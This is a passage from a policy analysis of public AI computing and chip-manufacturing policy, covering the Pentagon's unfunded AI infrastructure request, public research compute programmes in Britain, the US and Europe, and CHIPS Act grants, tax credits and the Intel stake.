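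The government can guarantee access to computing power by owning a data centre or by contracting for dedicated capacity. Neither such a contract nor a priority order under the Defense Production Act can produce a suitable data centre at short notice, so someone has to build the classified site before the emergency. Whether the government commits the money in time matters more than whether it or a contractor owns the site.

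A government that owns its chips is also protected against a supplier withdrawing them or changing the terms when a contract ends. But the developer of a model still decides whether to supply the weights and on what conditions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A state that also wanted to be independent of the AI companies would have to train its own leading models, which is a much larger undertaking than running theirs.

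### A single national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work. It envisaged long-term federal contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. A more centralised version would bring the leading researchers, models and chips into one project in government-secured facilities.

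*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, examined what such an effort would require. The study came from Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on the security risks of AI, and used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. The Harrises interviewed specialists in cyber operations, data centre construction and AI development, and concluded that the leading AI companies and their data centres were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. They thought builders had to design security into a site from the start, and warned that many data centres then under construction might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard later.

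A single government project would face less of the competitive pressure that the Institute for Progress blames for weak security, because it would have no domestic rivals. It could require security clearances for all staff, keep model weights in a few guarded places and direct scarce chips to the work it considered most urgent. Intelligence agencies could also protect a few sites more thoroughly than they could protect every company's data centres.

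The same concentration would give an attacker fewer and more valuable targets, and one successful spy could reach everything. It would also give enormous power to whoever directed the project, a danger the Harrises treat as an oversight problem to be solved in the project's design.

A national project would need far more compute than the Pentagon has requested. At Amazon's cost per gigawatt, a single 5 GW cluster would come to about $190 billion, more than six times the AI Arsenal. The government could save much of that by taking over or contracting for clusters that companies already have, but the Harrises considered those sites hard to secure. A project confined to new, purpose-built facilities would be safer but would start years behind the companies unless they waited for it.

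### What Congress has funded

By early December 2026 Congress had not approved any of the $46 billion. The administration had requested all of it outside the regular defence budget, as part of $350 billion in one-time mandatory spending that it expected Republicans to pass through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to advance. The $4.2 billion line had also received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

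Senior Republicans doubted the plan from the start. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee on defence spending, said in June that it was "safe to conclude" there would be no further reconciliation bill (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The House later adopted an outline by two votes, but it contained only $60 billion for defence. The full request for AI infrastructure would have taken more than three-quarters of that, and the Pentagon also wanted $47 billion to replace munitions after the war with Iran. The Senate did not vote on an outline before the midterm elections in November.

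The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and President Trump urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before then. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was unsure he had the votes. A week later, with 16 days left in session, House Republicans said the package had no chance of passing unless it came with spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

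The annual defence bill offered another route. The Senate's version would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The bill puts $40.6 billion into new multi-year munitions contracts and moves $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else the committee moved, less than half the cost of the AI Arsenal, so the committee clearly did not move the whole plan.

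The appropriators also object to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half the funds from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after the law passed. It argues that companies invest in new capacity when they can expect steady orders. The argument applies well to compute, because a single payment could fill a data centre with chips but would not pay for new ones four years later.

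In June the House committee added language to its defence bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases, according to Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. Such reviews could slow government-owned sites as well as commercial ones.

In June, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, mostly for defence and prompted by the war. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no dedicated funding in the request for the president's recent orders to speed up the government's use of AI. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey acknowledges that his company, which sells AI planning software to the military, would benefit from such funding. He adds that commands usually buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and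 that the war had drained those accounts. New data centres would not help those commands much if they could not afford the software to use them.

The intelligence agencies' $9 billion is harder to trace because much of their budget is secret. Their regular funding comes through the same annual bill as the Pentagon's, and Congress had not enacted that bill either. The $800 million that the administration moved in May is the only part of these requests publicly known to have become available.

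Congress instead kept the government running on a *continuing resolution*, a temporary law that generally extends the previous year's spending and bars new programmes. The House cleared one on 1 September that lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On 8 December House appropriators proposed a further extension that would provide full-year money for Congress's operations, military construction and veterans' programmes (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). The Pentagon requested its AI infrastructure under equipment and operations, which belong to the defence bill, so the extension would leave the AI Arsenal without funding.

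## The case for public computing for researchers, firms and smaller countries

The Pentagon wants its AI Arsenal for the government's own use. Supporters of public compute want governments to fund computing for outsiders too. They worry that otherwise the few companies with most of the chips will decide which AI research happens and who profits from it.

Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, use the economics of public goods to argue that governments should treat compute as one of the research needs they fund. A scientific finding is a public good because anyone can use it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A university cannot charge everyone who benefits from its discoveries, so it struggles to earn back the cost of expensive chips. Governments already fund research for this reason.

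The argument is weaker for start-ups, which can sell what they make. Nagar and Eaves acknowledge that American start-ups may be able to raise private money instead. Most public programmes still serve companies as well as researchers, and ministers often add that their country must not depend on foreigners for its AI.

### Research, industry and independence

Researchers, firms and smaller countries need different machines and rules, though proponents of public computing often present serving them as a single aim. Independent researchers need reliable hardware, help in using it and freedom to publish, but it hardly matters to them where the chips come from. They may study why models fail or test models for dangers, work that a developer might neglect or prefer to keep private.

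A government that wants to help domestic firms has to allocate compute quickly and let companies keep some results private. It may also want to buy hardware from domestic chip designers, even if researchers would prefer proven products.

National independence is the hardest aim to meet. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article from June 2026, describes British firms that had started building on a leading model when a decision in another country cut off their access overnight. It concludes that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". A British supercomputer alone would not have solved the problem, because the firms would also have needed a replacement model whose weights they could download or had trained themselves. Most public machines also contain imported chips, which the country could not replace after a diplomatic quarrel.

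The aims also compete for the same computing time. In *Computing Commons*, a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, Davies and Vipra (2025) see a tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of uses in the public interest. They warn that governments trying to build "sovereign" AI may strengthen the dominant companies, because so few independent suppliers exist.

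### Buying machines, buying time and sharing centres

Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorted public compute into four types. In two, governments provide the machines directly, as general scientific supercomputers or as systems built for AI. In the third, public money supports a network of smaller regional centres. In the fourth, the government pays part of the bill when users rent from commercial providers.

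Direct ownership gives a government the most say over who uses the chips, but it has to choose the hardware years ahead and may choose badly. The designers of Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer, for example, used only general-purpose processors, which suit physical simulations but are poor at AI. Some of the people Davies and Vipra spoke to now think that was a mistake.

Vouchers and subsidies avoid this problem because users pick the chips they need. India dropped a plan for a single cluster of 10,000 chips and chose instead to subsidise approved users, with about 45.7 billion rupees over five years. Some Chinese cities offer vouchers that cut the price of computing for AI start-ups and researchers by 40–50%. But the money goes to existing cloud companies, and the government ends up with no machines. Davies and Vipra conclude that vouchers alone cannot provide national independence.

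Countries can also pool their money. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs supercomputers across Europe with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027, half from the EU and half from the participating states. EuroHPC reserves 50% of the computing time for researchers based in the EU, and member states control the rest. Research projects pay nothing. According to Nagar and Eaves, companies can also apply if they commit to publishing their results.

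### American pilots

The main federal programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, led by the National Science Foundation. It serves researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses, who can get time on federal supercomputers or on donors' systems. The government contributed $30 million and private partners $80 million, partly as cloud credits and other donations in kind. Companies therefore supplied nearly three-quarters of the resources, so a programme intended to widen access beyond companies depends on their continued donations.

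Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that NAIRR provided computing power equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which they thought was too little for the country's researchers, let alone other users. Scientists can also apply through older programmes for time on other public machines, including the Energy Department's, but Nagar and Eaves consider nearly all the major American programmes too small.

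California's CalCompute, a proposed public cluster for researchers and start-ups, is at an earlier stage. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, only created a body to study how the cluster might work, and set no budget or number of chips. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's leading universities access to shared computing.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

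Britain has published the most detail about its plans. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free computing time to academics, public bodies and small and medium-sized companies. It began with two supercomputers: Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn at Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guide for users, puts investment in the two at about £350 million by 2030. Cambridge has since added another machine, Zenith.

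The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, then the science ministry, promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Countries count these differently, so comparing their totals can be misleading. AIRR and NAIRR have similar numbers of comparable chips, but Nagar and Eaves give NAIRR only 3.77 exaFLOPS, which makes AIRR look more than five times as large.

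In June 2026, as part of a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, the government announced the largest piece of the expansion, a £750 million supercomputer that will mix established chips with new designs. Edinburgh is to get a separate £750 million machine, mainly for scientific simulation. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to offer a site, the AI machine should begin work in early 2028 and reach full service in the 2029–30 financial year, when it would draw 20–30 MW.

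The aims can compete for the same budget. About £400 million will go on novel and specialised chips, leaving £350 million for proven hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure. Of the £400 million, £150 million is an *advance market commitment*, a binding promise to buy chips not yet on the market if they meet an agreed specification. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the press release for the plan, ministers said they wanted British-designed chips to be a crucial part of the machine. They argued that 5% of a future trillion-dollar market would bring in $50 billion in revenue.

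An early customer can help a chip start-up survive, and Davies and Vipra suggest reserving some public capacity for testing hardware from smaller firms. But in this case, more than half the budget for a research machine depends on less established technology. If the new chips perform poorly or lack good software, much of the harm will fall on researchers.

### Who gets time on the British machines

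New users can start with the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to run four or five chips continuously. Small companies developing a product can ask for up to 20,000 through Rapid Access. Neither route has a closing date.

Larger projects compete for computing time. The *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so the total was enough for about five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest.

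Each applicant scores up to five rival proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline has their own application rejected. The organisers separate the reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking others down. They then sort the applications into three tiers. Projects in the top tier get priority, with a lottery if there is not enough computing time for all of them. Projects in the middle tier may win time by lottery until the budget runs out. Officials make the final decision.

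Companies face an extra limit because free computing counts as a subsidy. For early research, the compute can make up at most 70% of a small firm's project costs, or 60% of a medium-sized firm's, and the firm has to fund the rest. For work closer to a finished product, the limits fall to 45% and 35%.

Two government bodies have guaranteed time on AIRR and allocate it themselves. The AI Security Institute uses its share to test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. The Sovereign AI Unit gives time to British companies it supports, and in June 2026 the government doubled the amount available to them. Officials can also pause other users' projects to make room for urgent national work, so AIRR could serve as a small version of the reserve that OpenAI proposed in the United States.

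These rules favour ambition over equal access. The roadmap's principles include "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", and reviewers in the open access call consider an applicant's previous use of AI chips. Checking previous use helps to avoid wasting computing time on people who cannot use it. But Davies and Vipra warn that public programmes can end up benefiting a small set of users who already know the system, and the Gateway route only partly addresses that concern because its awards are small.

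### Canada and the European gigafactories

Canada plans a large public supercomputer under Canadian control. *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, names researchers and innovative firms as the intended users. One part of the programme will build and run the machine. The other will provide training, advice and data services, and connect the machine with Canada's existing system for allocating computing time. The government hopes to rely less on foreign suppliers and keep expertise and intellectual property in the country. The entry gives no budget or number of chips.

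The EU has a much larger plan, although its "AI gigafactories" are only partly public. In July 2026, after delays, it invited bids for up to seven sites to support the development of the most advanced AI. Officials hope to raise over €10 billion from the EU and its member states and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and that the chips will still be American.

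Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article, quotes the tender as requiring a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Each site needs at least €4–5 billion, and its owners will have to find paying customers. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised that the gigafactories will make Europe more independent and help start-ups train their own models. But if private investors supply two-thirds of the money, they will have good reason to prefer large customers to start-ups and universities.

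### What the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends

Davies and Vipra argue that a government should decide whom it wants to help before it chooses hardware. Their main worry is *value capture*, in which taxpayers fund the compute and private companies keep the benefits. A chipmaker can capture value by charging governments high prices, and another company can do so by training a model on a public machine and keeping all the earnings.

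One proposal is to attach conditions to free computing time. Users might have to publish their findings, share their trained models or carry out safety tests, but could still sell products later. Several governments are considering such rules, but few ask for a share of profits or equity. The published scoring criteria for Britain's open access call cover ethics and responsible research but not open publication.

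Independent boards that include academics and civil society could reduce the influence of large technology companies over public programmes. Davies and Vipra also want governments to pay for technical staff, since many researchers have never used a supercomputer and some governments rely on the chipmakers to train them. Funding should be secure for a decade, with regular chances to change the hardware. They think even a well-run programme would leave the market concentrated, so competition authorities would also have to act.

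This advice is based on interviews and policy documents. It describes plausible ways a programme could fail, but provides little evidence that conditions on users would increase public benefit, or that firms would still apply if the conditions were strict.

Britain has begun to measure the results of public computing. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. People who received free computing have reason to speak well of it, so a comparison with unsuccessful applicants would be more convincing. The open access call could allow such a comparison, because a lottery helps decide which applicants in the middle tier get time.

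### Whether the systems are too small

Critics object that public systems cannot train leading models, and the figures support this. The table compares some of these systems with OpenAI's estimated compute use. The figure for 2030 assumes that Britain increases the number of chips in Isambard-AI twentyfold.

| System or allocation | Approximate size in H100-class chips |
|---|---|
| Largest award in Britain's open access call, used over six months | 320 |
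| NAIRR pilot, 2025 | 5,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 |
| Britain's AIRR in 2030, if it meets its target | 109,000 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million |

Even in 2030, AIRR would have about 6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A cluster of 109,000 chips could train a capable model, but AIRR will spread its capacity over several sites and hundreds of projects. DSIT expects public systems to make up only a small share of British compute. It forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, and the new supercomputer would draw at most 0.03 GW.

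The gigafactories come closer. At the price per gigawatt implied by Amazon's plans for the American government, €4–5 billion would buy roughly 60,000 to 80,000 current chips, enough for large training runs if one customer could afford to rent the whole site. All seven together would have somewhat less capacity than the 1.3 GW that Amazon intends to build for federal agencies.

Supporters reply that most users do not want to train a leading model. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters for development work. A university can also run and test an open model, one whose weights the developer has published, on a small part of a machine like Isambard-AI.

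British demand supports this reply for individual projects. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million chip-hours in total. The average request was about 330,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running 38 chips for a year. Together, however, the requests would have used all of Isambard-AI's capacity for about 17 months. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the compute is free, but the total suggests that the system is too small for the number of users, even if it suits most of their projects.

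London Economics found that AIRR had met demand during the period it studied, but saw signs that capacity was becoming tight as start-ups received more time. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of British demand for advanced compute. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that total demand is 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, since Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million, or little more than 0.1%. The 15% may be based on users' survey answers rather than computing hours, and Technopolis notes that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national facilities.

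Independent safety research faces some obstacles that more compute would not remove. Some problems may appear only in the largest models, and outsiders need the developer's permission to examine a private model's weights. The AI Security Institute can negotiate for access on behalf of the state, but a university group with a few hundred thousand hours on Isambard-AI will usually have to work with open models.

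## The case for making advanced chips at home

Almost every machine described so far runs on chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, whether a company, a ministry or a university owns it. A government that buys computing power therefore still depends on factories abroad. Supporters of domestic fabs want a chip supply that would continue through a war or blockade around Taiwan, chips that a secure site can trust, more say over who gets scarce processors, and industrial jobs. A plant that serves one of these aims well may do little for another, though politicians often treat them as one.

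### Insurance against losing Taiwan

Even a mild interruption in chip supplies is expensive. The 2021 shortage lasted months and mostly affected older kinds of chip. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a White House economic adviser's estimate that it cost the United States about $240 billion, or 1% of that year's economic output. *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites estimates that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might cost the world economy $2.7 trillion, and an all-out war $10 trillion.

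Subsidies look cheap beside these figures, but a domestic plant would prevent only part of the loss. TSMC's first Arizona plant, Fab 21, makes up to 24,000 wafers a month, which Pollard and Brown put at 2.3% of the world's advanced output in 2026. That might supply the armed forces and a few essential industries but leave most of the economy short of chips.

Protecting the AI industry from a supply crisis would require far more domestic chipmaking capacity, along with memory and packaging, all running before the crisis began. TSMC has started building a packaging plant in Arizona, which it expects to open by 2029. A blockade of Taiwan before then could leave American fabs with finished wafers and too few places to package them.

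Official and industry forecasts are more optimistic. In April 2024 NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the chip subsidies, expected the United States to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecasts a US share of at least 28% of advanced capacity. Both bodies were promoting the subsidies, and both forecasts depend on companies finishing plants they had only announced.

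### Chips that a secure site can trust

A spy inside a foreign fab could try to add a hidden circuit that leaks data or disables a machine on command. The buyer would struggle to find it, because an AI processor contains billions of microscopic parts. A domestic fab with guards and vetted staff would make this tampering harder.

This aim requires much less capacity than insurance does. A wafer holds roughly 60 processors of the largest size, and each of Nvidia's current AI chips uses two. At Amazon's cost per gigawatt, the Pentagon's AI Arsenal could afford perhaps 400,000 chips. Fab 21 could make the processors for all of them in about a month, even if a fair number were defective.

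But an attacker could also interfere outside the fab, through the design files, the patterned masks, the memory, the packaging or the software that starts the chip. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that a fab TSMC has proposed in Texas would include its own mask shop, which would remove one outside supplier. For a secure data centre, a small production line with every step guarded would be more useful than a huge commercial fab that sends its wafers elsewhere for packaging.

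The Pentagon's Secure Enclave programme comes closest to this idea. It uses CHIPS Act money to secure a supply of advanced chips for national security, and Intel, the largest American company that both designs and makes processors, has a $3.2 billion award under it. But TSMC still makes Nvidia's leading AI processors, so an Intel production line would be of little direct benefit to a secure data centre that uses them unless Nvidia moved some of its manufacturing there.

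### A say over who gets the chips

A state has legal authority over the fabs on its territory. In a shortage it could order them to serve domestic customers first, or stop them from exporting. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who wrote the original chip subsidy bill with Mark Warner, argues more broadly in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (2026) that domestic chipmaking is part of the contest over AI.

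The United States already has much of this power without domestic fabs. It cut Huawei off from TSMC even though the plants were in Taiwan, because chipmakers everywhere rely on American equipment and software. A domestic fab mainly adds the ability to redirect finished chips in an emergency, and protection against another government doing the same. The gain is larger for a country that controls few other parts of the supply chain, but such a country would find it harder to build a competitive fab.

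Bargaining power depends on making a large share of something that others cannot easily buy elsewhere, which for AI means leading-edge processors and high-bandwidth memory in commercial volumes. Bargaining power also requires legal rights over the output. The CHIPS Act terms that the Congressional Research Service describes concern building the plants, and give the government no general right to buy their chips first.

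### Jobs

NIST expected TSMC's first three Arizona fabs to create about 6,000 permanent manufacturing jobs and more than 20,000 temporary construction jobs. The planned $6.6 billion grant alone is about $1.1 million for each permanent job. Counting jobs at suppliers would lower that figure, while counting the loans and tax credit would raise it.

Industry forecasts for the whole country are much higher, at 70,000 jobs in chip plants and 335,000 in the wider economy, but Pollard and Brown advise policymakers to treat such numbers with caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association has also predicted that 67,000 of the industry's new jobs will go unfilled by 2030 for lack of qualified people. If that is right, some new plants will hire engineers away from other employers, so the net gain in jobs will be smaller than forecast.

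A government that mainly wants jobs has no particular reason to favour leading-edge chips. Plants that make older chips for cars and weapons also employ people, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that these plants can train workers for more advanced ones later.

Jobs help explain why the subsidies have support in both parties. Cornyn told the Senate that he cared most about the investment the law brought to Texas (Senator Cornyn's office, *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom*, 2026). The state has put more than $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023 (Cobler, *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing thanks to public grants*, 2026).

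### Grants and loans

The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for manufacturing pays for grants and for the cost of government loans. A company applies with a plan for a plant and signs a preliminary agreement, which does not guarantee money. Officials then examine its finances and negotiate a final contract with a list of milestones. The company pays for the work first, and the government reimburses part of the cost each time the company reaches a milestone. The last milestone is due in October 2033.

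By the end of January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. About 59% was for leading-edge processors and other logic chips, 20% for leading-edge memory, and 10% for current and older types of chip. Two of the companies, TSMC and SK Hynix, also received a total of $5.5 billion in loans. The loans cost the public much less than grants of the same size if the companies repay them.

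| Company | Grants and loans, up to | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Leading-edge logic chips |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Leading-edge logic chips |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Leading-edge logic chips |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Older types of chip |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | Older types of chip |
| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory |
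| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Advanced packaging |

Four companies received about 84% of the total. SK Hynix and Amkor, which won the two large awards mainly for packaging, received less than 4%, although TSMC and Intel also have packaging projects. The programme therefore put most of its money into fabs, while the AI industry's worst shortages since 2024 have been in packaging and memory. Congress designed the law in 2021 and 2022, when carmakers were short of ordinary chips and few people expected the AI boom.

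Twelve more companies had signed preliminary agreements but, as of June 2026, had no final award on public record. Most planned small projects. The largest proposed award was $750 million for Wolfspeed, which makes chips for power equipment.

The Trump administration has tried to get more investment for the same money. In March 2025 the president called on Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would do more to bring fabs to the United States. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion, which reduced its grant from about 10% of that investment to 4%. Micron also promised to invest more, and received an extra $275 million. Samsung's award was still 12.8% of its planned spending.

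A lower percentage is a better bargain only if the company builds what it promises and would not have built it anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that chipmakers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the subsidies. This is some evidence that they responded to the prospect of subsidies, but it does not show how much less they would have planned to build without them.

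### The tax credit and its deadline

The largest public cost may come from a tax credit. The CHIPS Act let companies claim back 25% of what they spend on fabs and on factories that make chipmaking equipment. A law passed in 2025 raised this to 35% for property that enters service after that year. A company that spends $10 billion on qualifying buildings and machines now gets a credit of $3.5 billion. The credit is refundable, so if the company owes less than that in tax, the Treasury pays it the difference in cash.

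Unlike the grants, the credit has no overall budget, and officials do not choose which companies receive it. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that companies could invest up to $81 billion a year in American fabs and packaging plants by 2030, up from $24 billion in 2025 (Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*). If all of that spending qualified, the credit would cost $28 billion a year, nearly as much as the government awarded in grants under the whole CHIPS Act.

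Companies can claim the credit only for plants they start building by 31 December 2026. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the 2025 law raised the rate but kept this deadline. A company that starts in time can keep claiming the credit as it installs equipment in later years. For example, TSMC estimated in a filing for local tax breaks that its proposed Texas fab would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion of equipment that it would mostly buy in 2030. The federal credit on the equipment alone would come to $4.9 billion, and TSMC would lose it if construction began after the deadline and Congress had not changed the law.

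Congress had not extended the credit by late November 2026, despite support from both parties. In August, Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, called for an extension. On 19 November, Cornyn and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. The bill went to the Finance Committee, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), a report by the South Korean outlet iNews24. An earlier House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and expand it to cover materials used in chipmaking.

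The main obstacle is probably time, because Congress also had to deal with government funding and the annual defence policy bill before its session ended. In October the law firm WilmerHale predicted in *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) that Democrats would have more reason to put off broad deals until January if they won both chambers, which they then did. A narrow tax deal could still pass, and Congress has sometimes revived expired tax breaks retroactively, but a company deciding whether to start building in early 2027 cannot count on either.

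SEMI argues that the deadline is too early because companies need years to find a site, obtain permits and arrange finance. It also points to rival offers, such as South Korea's tax incentives. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues instead that the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI boom is to let the credit expire.

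Michel has a point that cheaper production helps the wealthy companies that buy AI chips. TSMC also brought forward its second Arizona fab because of demand for AI, which suggests that some investment would happen with less government help. But demand does not determine where a company builds. Without the credit, TSMC might meet the same demand from Taiwan, which would save public money but leave the United States less protected if that supply were disrupted.

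### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Tariffs on imported chips push companies to produce in the United States without payment from the Treasury. The president can impose them under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security. American buyers bear most of the cost, because they either pay the tax or switch to more expensive domestic chips. A broad tariff on AI processors would therefore raise the cost of the data centres the administration wants companies to build. In January 2026 President Trump set a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempted those going to American data centres.

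The threat of wider tariffs helped produce a trade deal with Taiwan the same month. Taiwanese technology companies committed to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan promised at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, under which its government covers lenders' losses if a company fails to repay. Under the January terms, a company building an American fab can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is finished.

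The deal ties tariff relief to new plants, which gives companies a reason to build them as long as the threat of tariffs is credible. TSMC had announced its $165 billion plan for Arizona ten months earlier, so it is unclear how much of the $250 billion the deal added. If the whole plan counts towards that minimum commitment, the deal added at most $85 billion.

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that tariffs cannot replace the tax credit, because tariffs give a company a reason to build in the United States while the credit makes the plant affordable. He wants Congress to extend the credit to 2032, a year later than the Cornyn–Kelly bill would. He also compares the CHIPS Act's $39 billion with the roughly $47.5 billion in China's latest national chip fund. He warns that China could repeat in chips its success with liquid-crystal displays, where state money helped its companies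 take 72% of the market by 2024.

### What the government gained and gave up at Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to turn most of Intel's subsidies into shares, providing $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS Act grant, and $3.2 billion was its Secure Enclave award. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

The public thus gained an asset it can sell if Intel recovers, whereas an ordinary grant would have given it only a limited claim on future profits. The government also gained an option to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. The government wants at least one American company to be able to make leading-edge chips, and Intel's chief financial officer said the option would discourage the company from selling its fabs.

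In return, the government released Intel from the project milestones in its original grant contract, under which the company was paid only as it completed agreed stages of work at its commercial fabs. Intel would now get the $5.7 billion as soon as practicable, whether or not it finished the plants. The Secure Enclave money was still subject to its own conditions.

This was a significant concession because, a month earlier, Intel had repeated that it might cancel its delayed fab in Ohio if it could not find more customers. Under the old contract, the government could have withheld money if Intel stopped building. As a shareholder, the government has less direct influence, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

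Intel was still building in Ohio in June 2026, by which time it had gone from having too few customers to having too few fabs. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, reports that the company cancelled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity. This gives some support to public insurance, since a company that builds only for the demand it can see may have no spare capacity in an emergency. It also supports the milestones, which tied public money to plants that Intel might otherwise have dropped.

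The arrangement is also legally uncertain, and Intel has warned investors that courts, Congress or a later administration could void it. The government has not applied the same terms to every company. GlobalFoundries, for example, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it.

### Japan's Rapidus and the European Chips Act

Japan has made a more concentrated bet on a new company, Rapidus. Toyota, Sony and six other firms founded it in 2022 to use IBM technology to make 2-nanometre chips, which are close to the most advanced available. It aims to begin mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. The founders put in only about ¥7 billion, so the state carries most of the early risk. By late 2025 the government had promised about ¥1.7 trillion and planned to raise its support to about ¥2.9 trillion.

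If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have leading-edge production under domestic control, which a TSMC subsidiary cannot provide. The plan is risky because Rapidus has no record of mass production and has to win customers from TSMC. Japan has hedged by subsidising TSMC as well. TSMC and its Japanese partners completed a plant for older types of chip in Kumamoto in 2024, and TSMC is building a leading-edge fab next to it.

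The European Chips Act of 2023 spreads its support more widely. It aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. Much of the public money comes from national governments, which can subsidise plants under the Act if they are the first of their kind in Europe. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, cited a forecast that the share would reach only 11.7%.

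The European plants also do little for AI. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC's joint venture in Germany will make older-generation chips, mainly for Bosch and other European customers. These could protect carmakers from another shortage like the one in 2021, but they could not supply processors for the EU's AI gigafactories. Intel planned a leading-edge fab in Germany but abandoned it in 2025.

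### Morris Chang's objection

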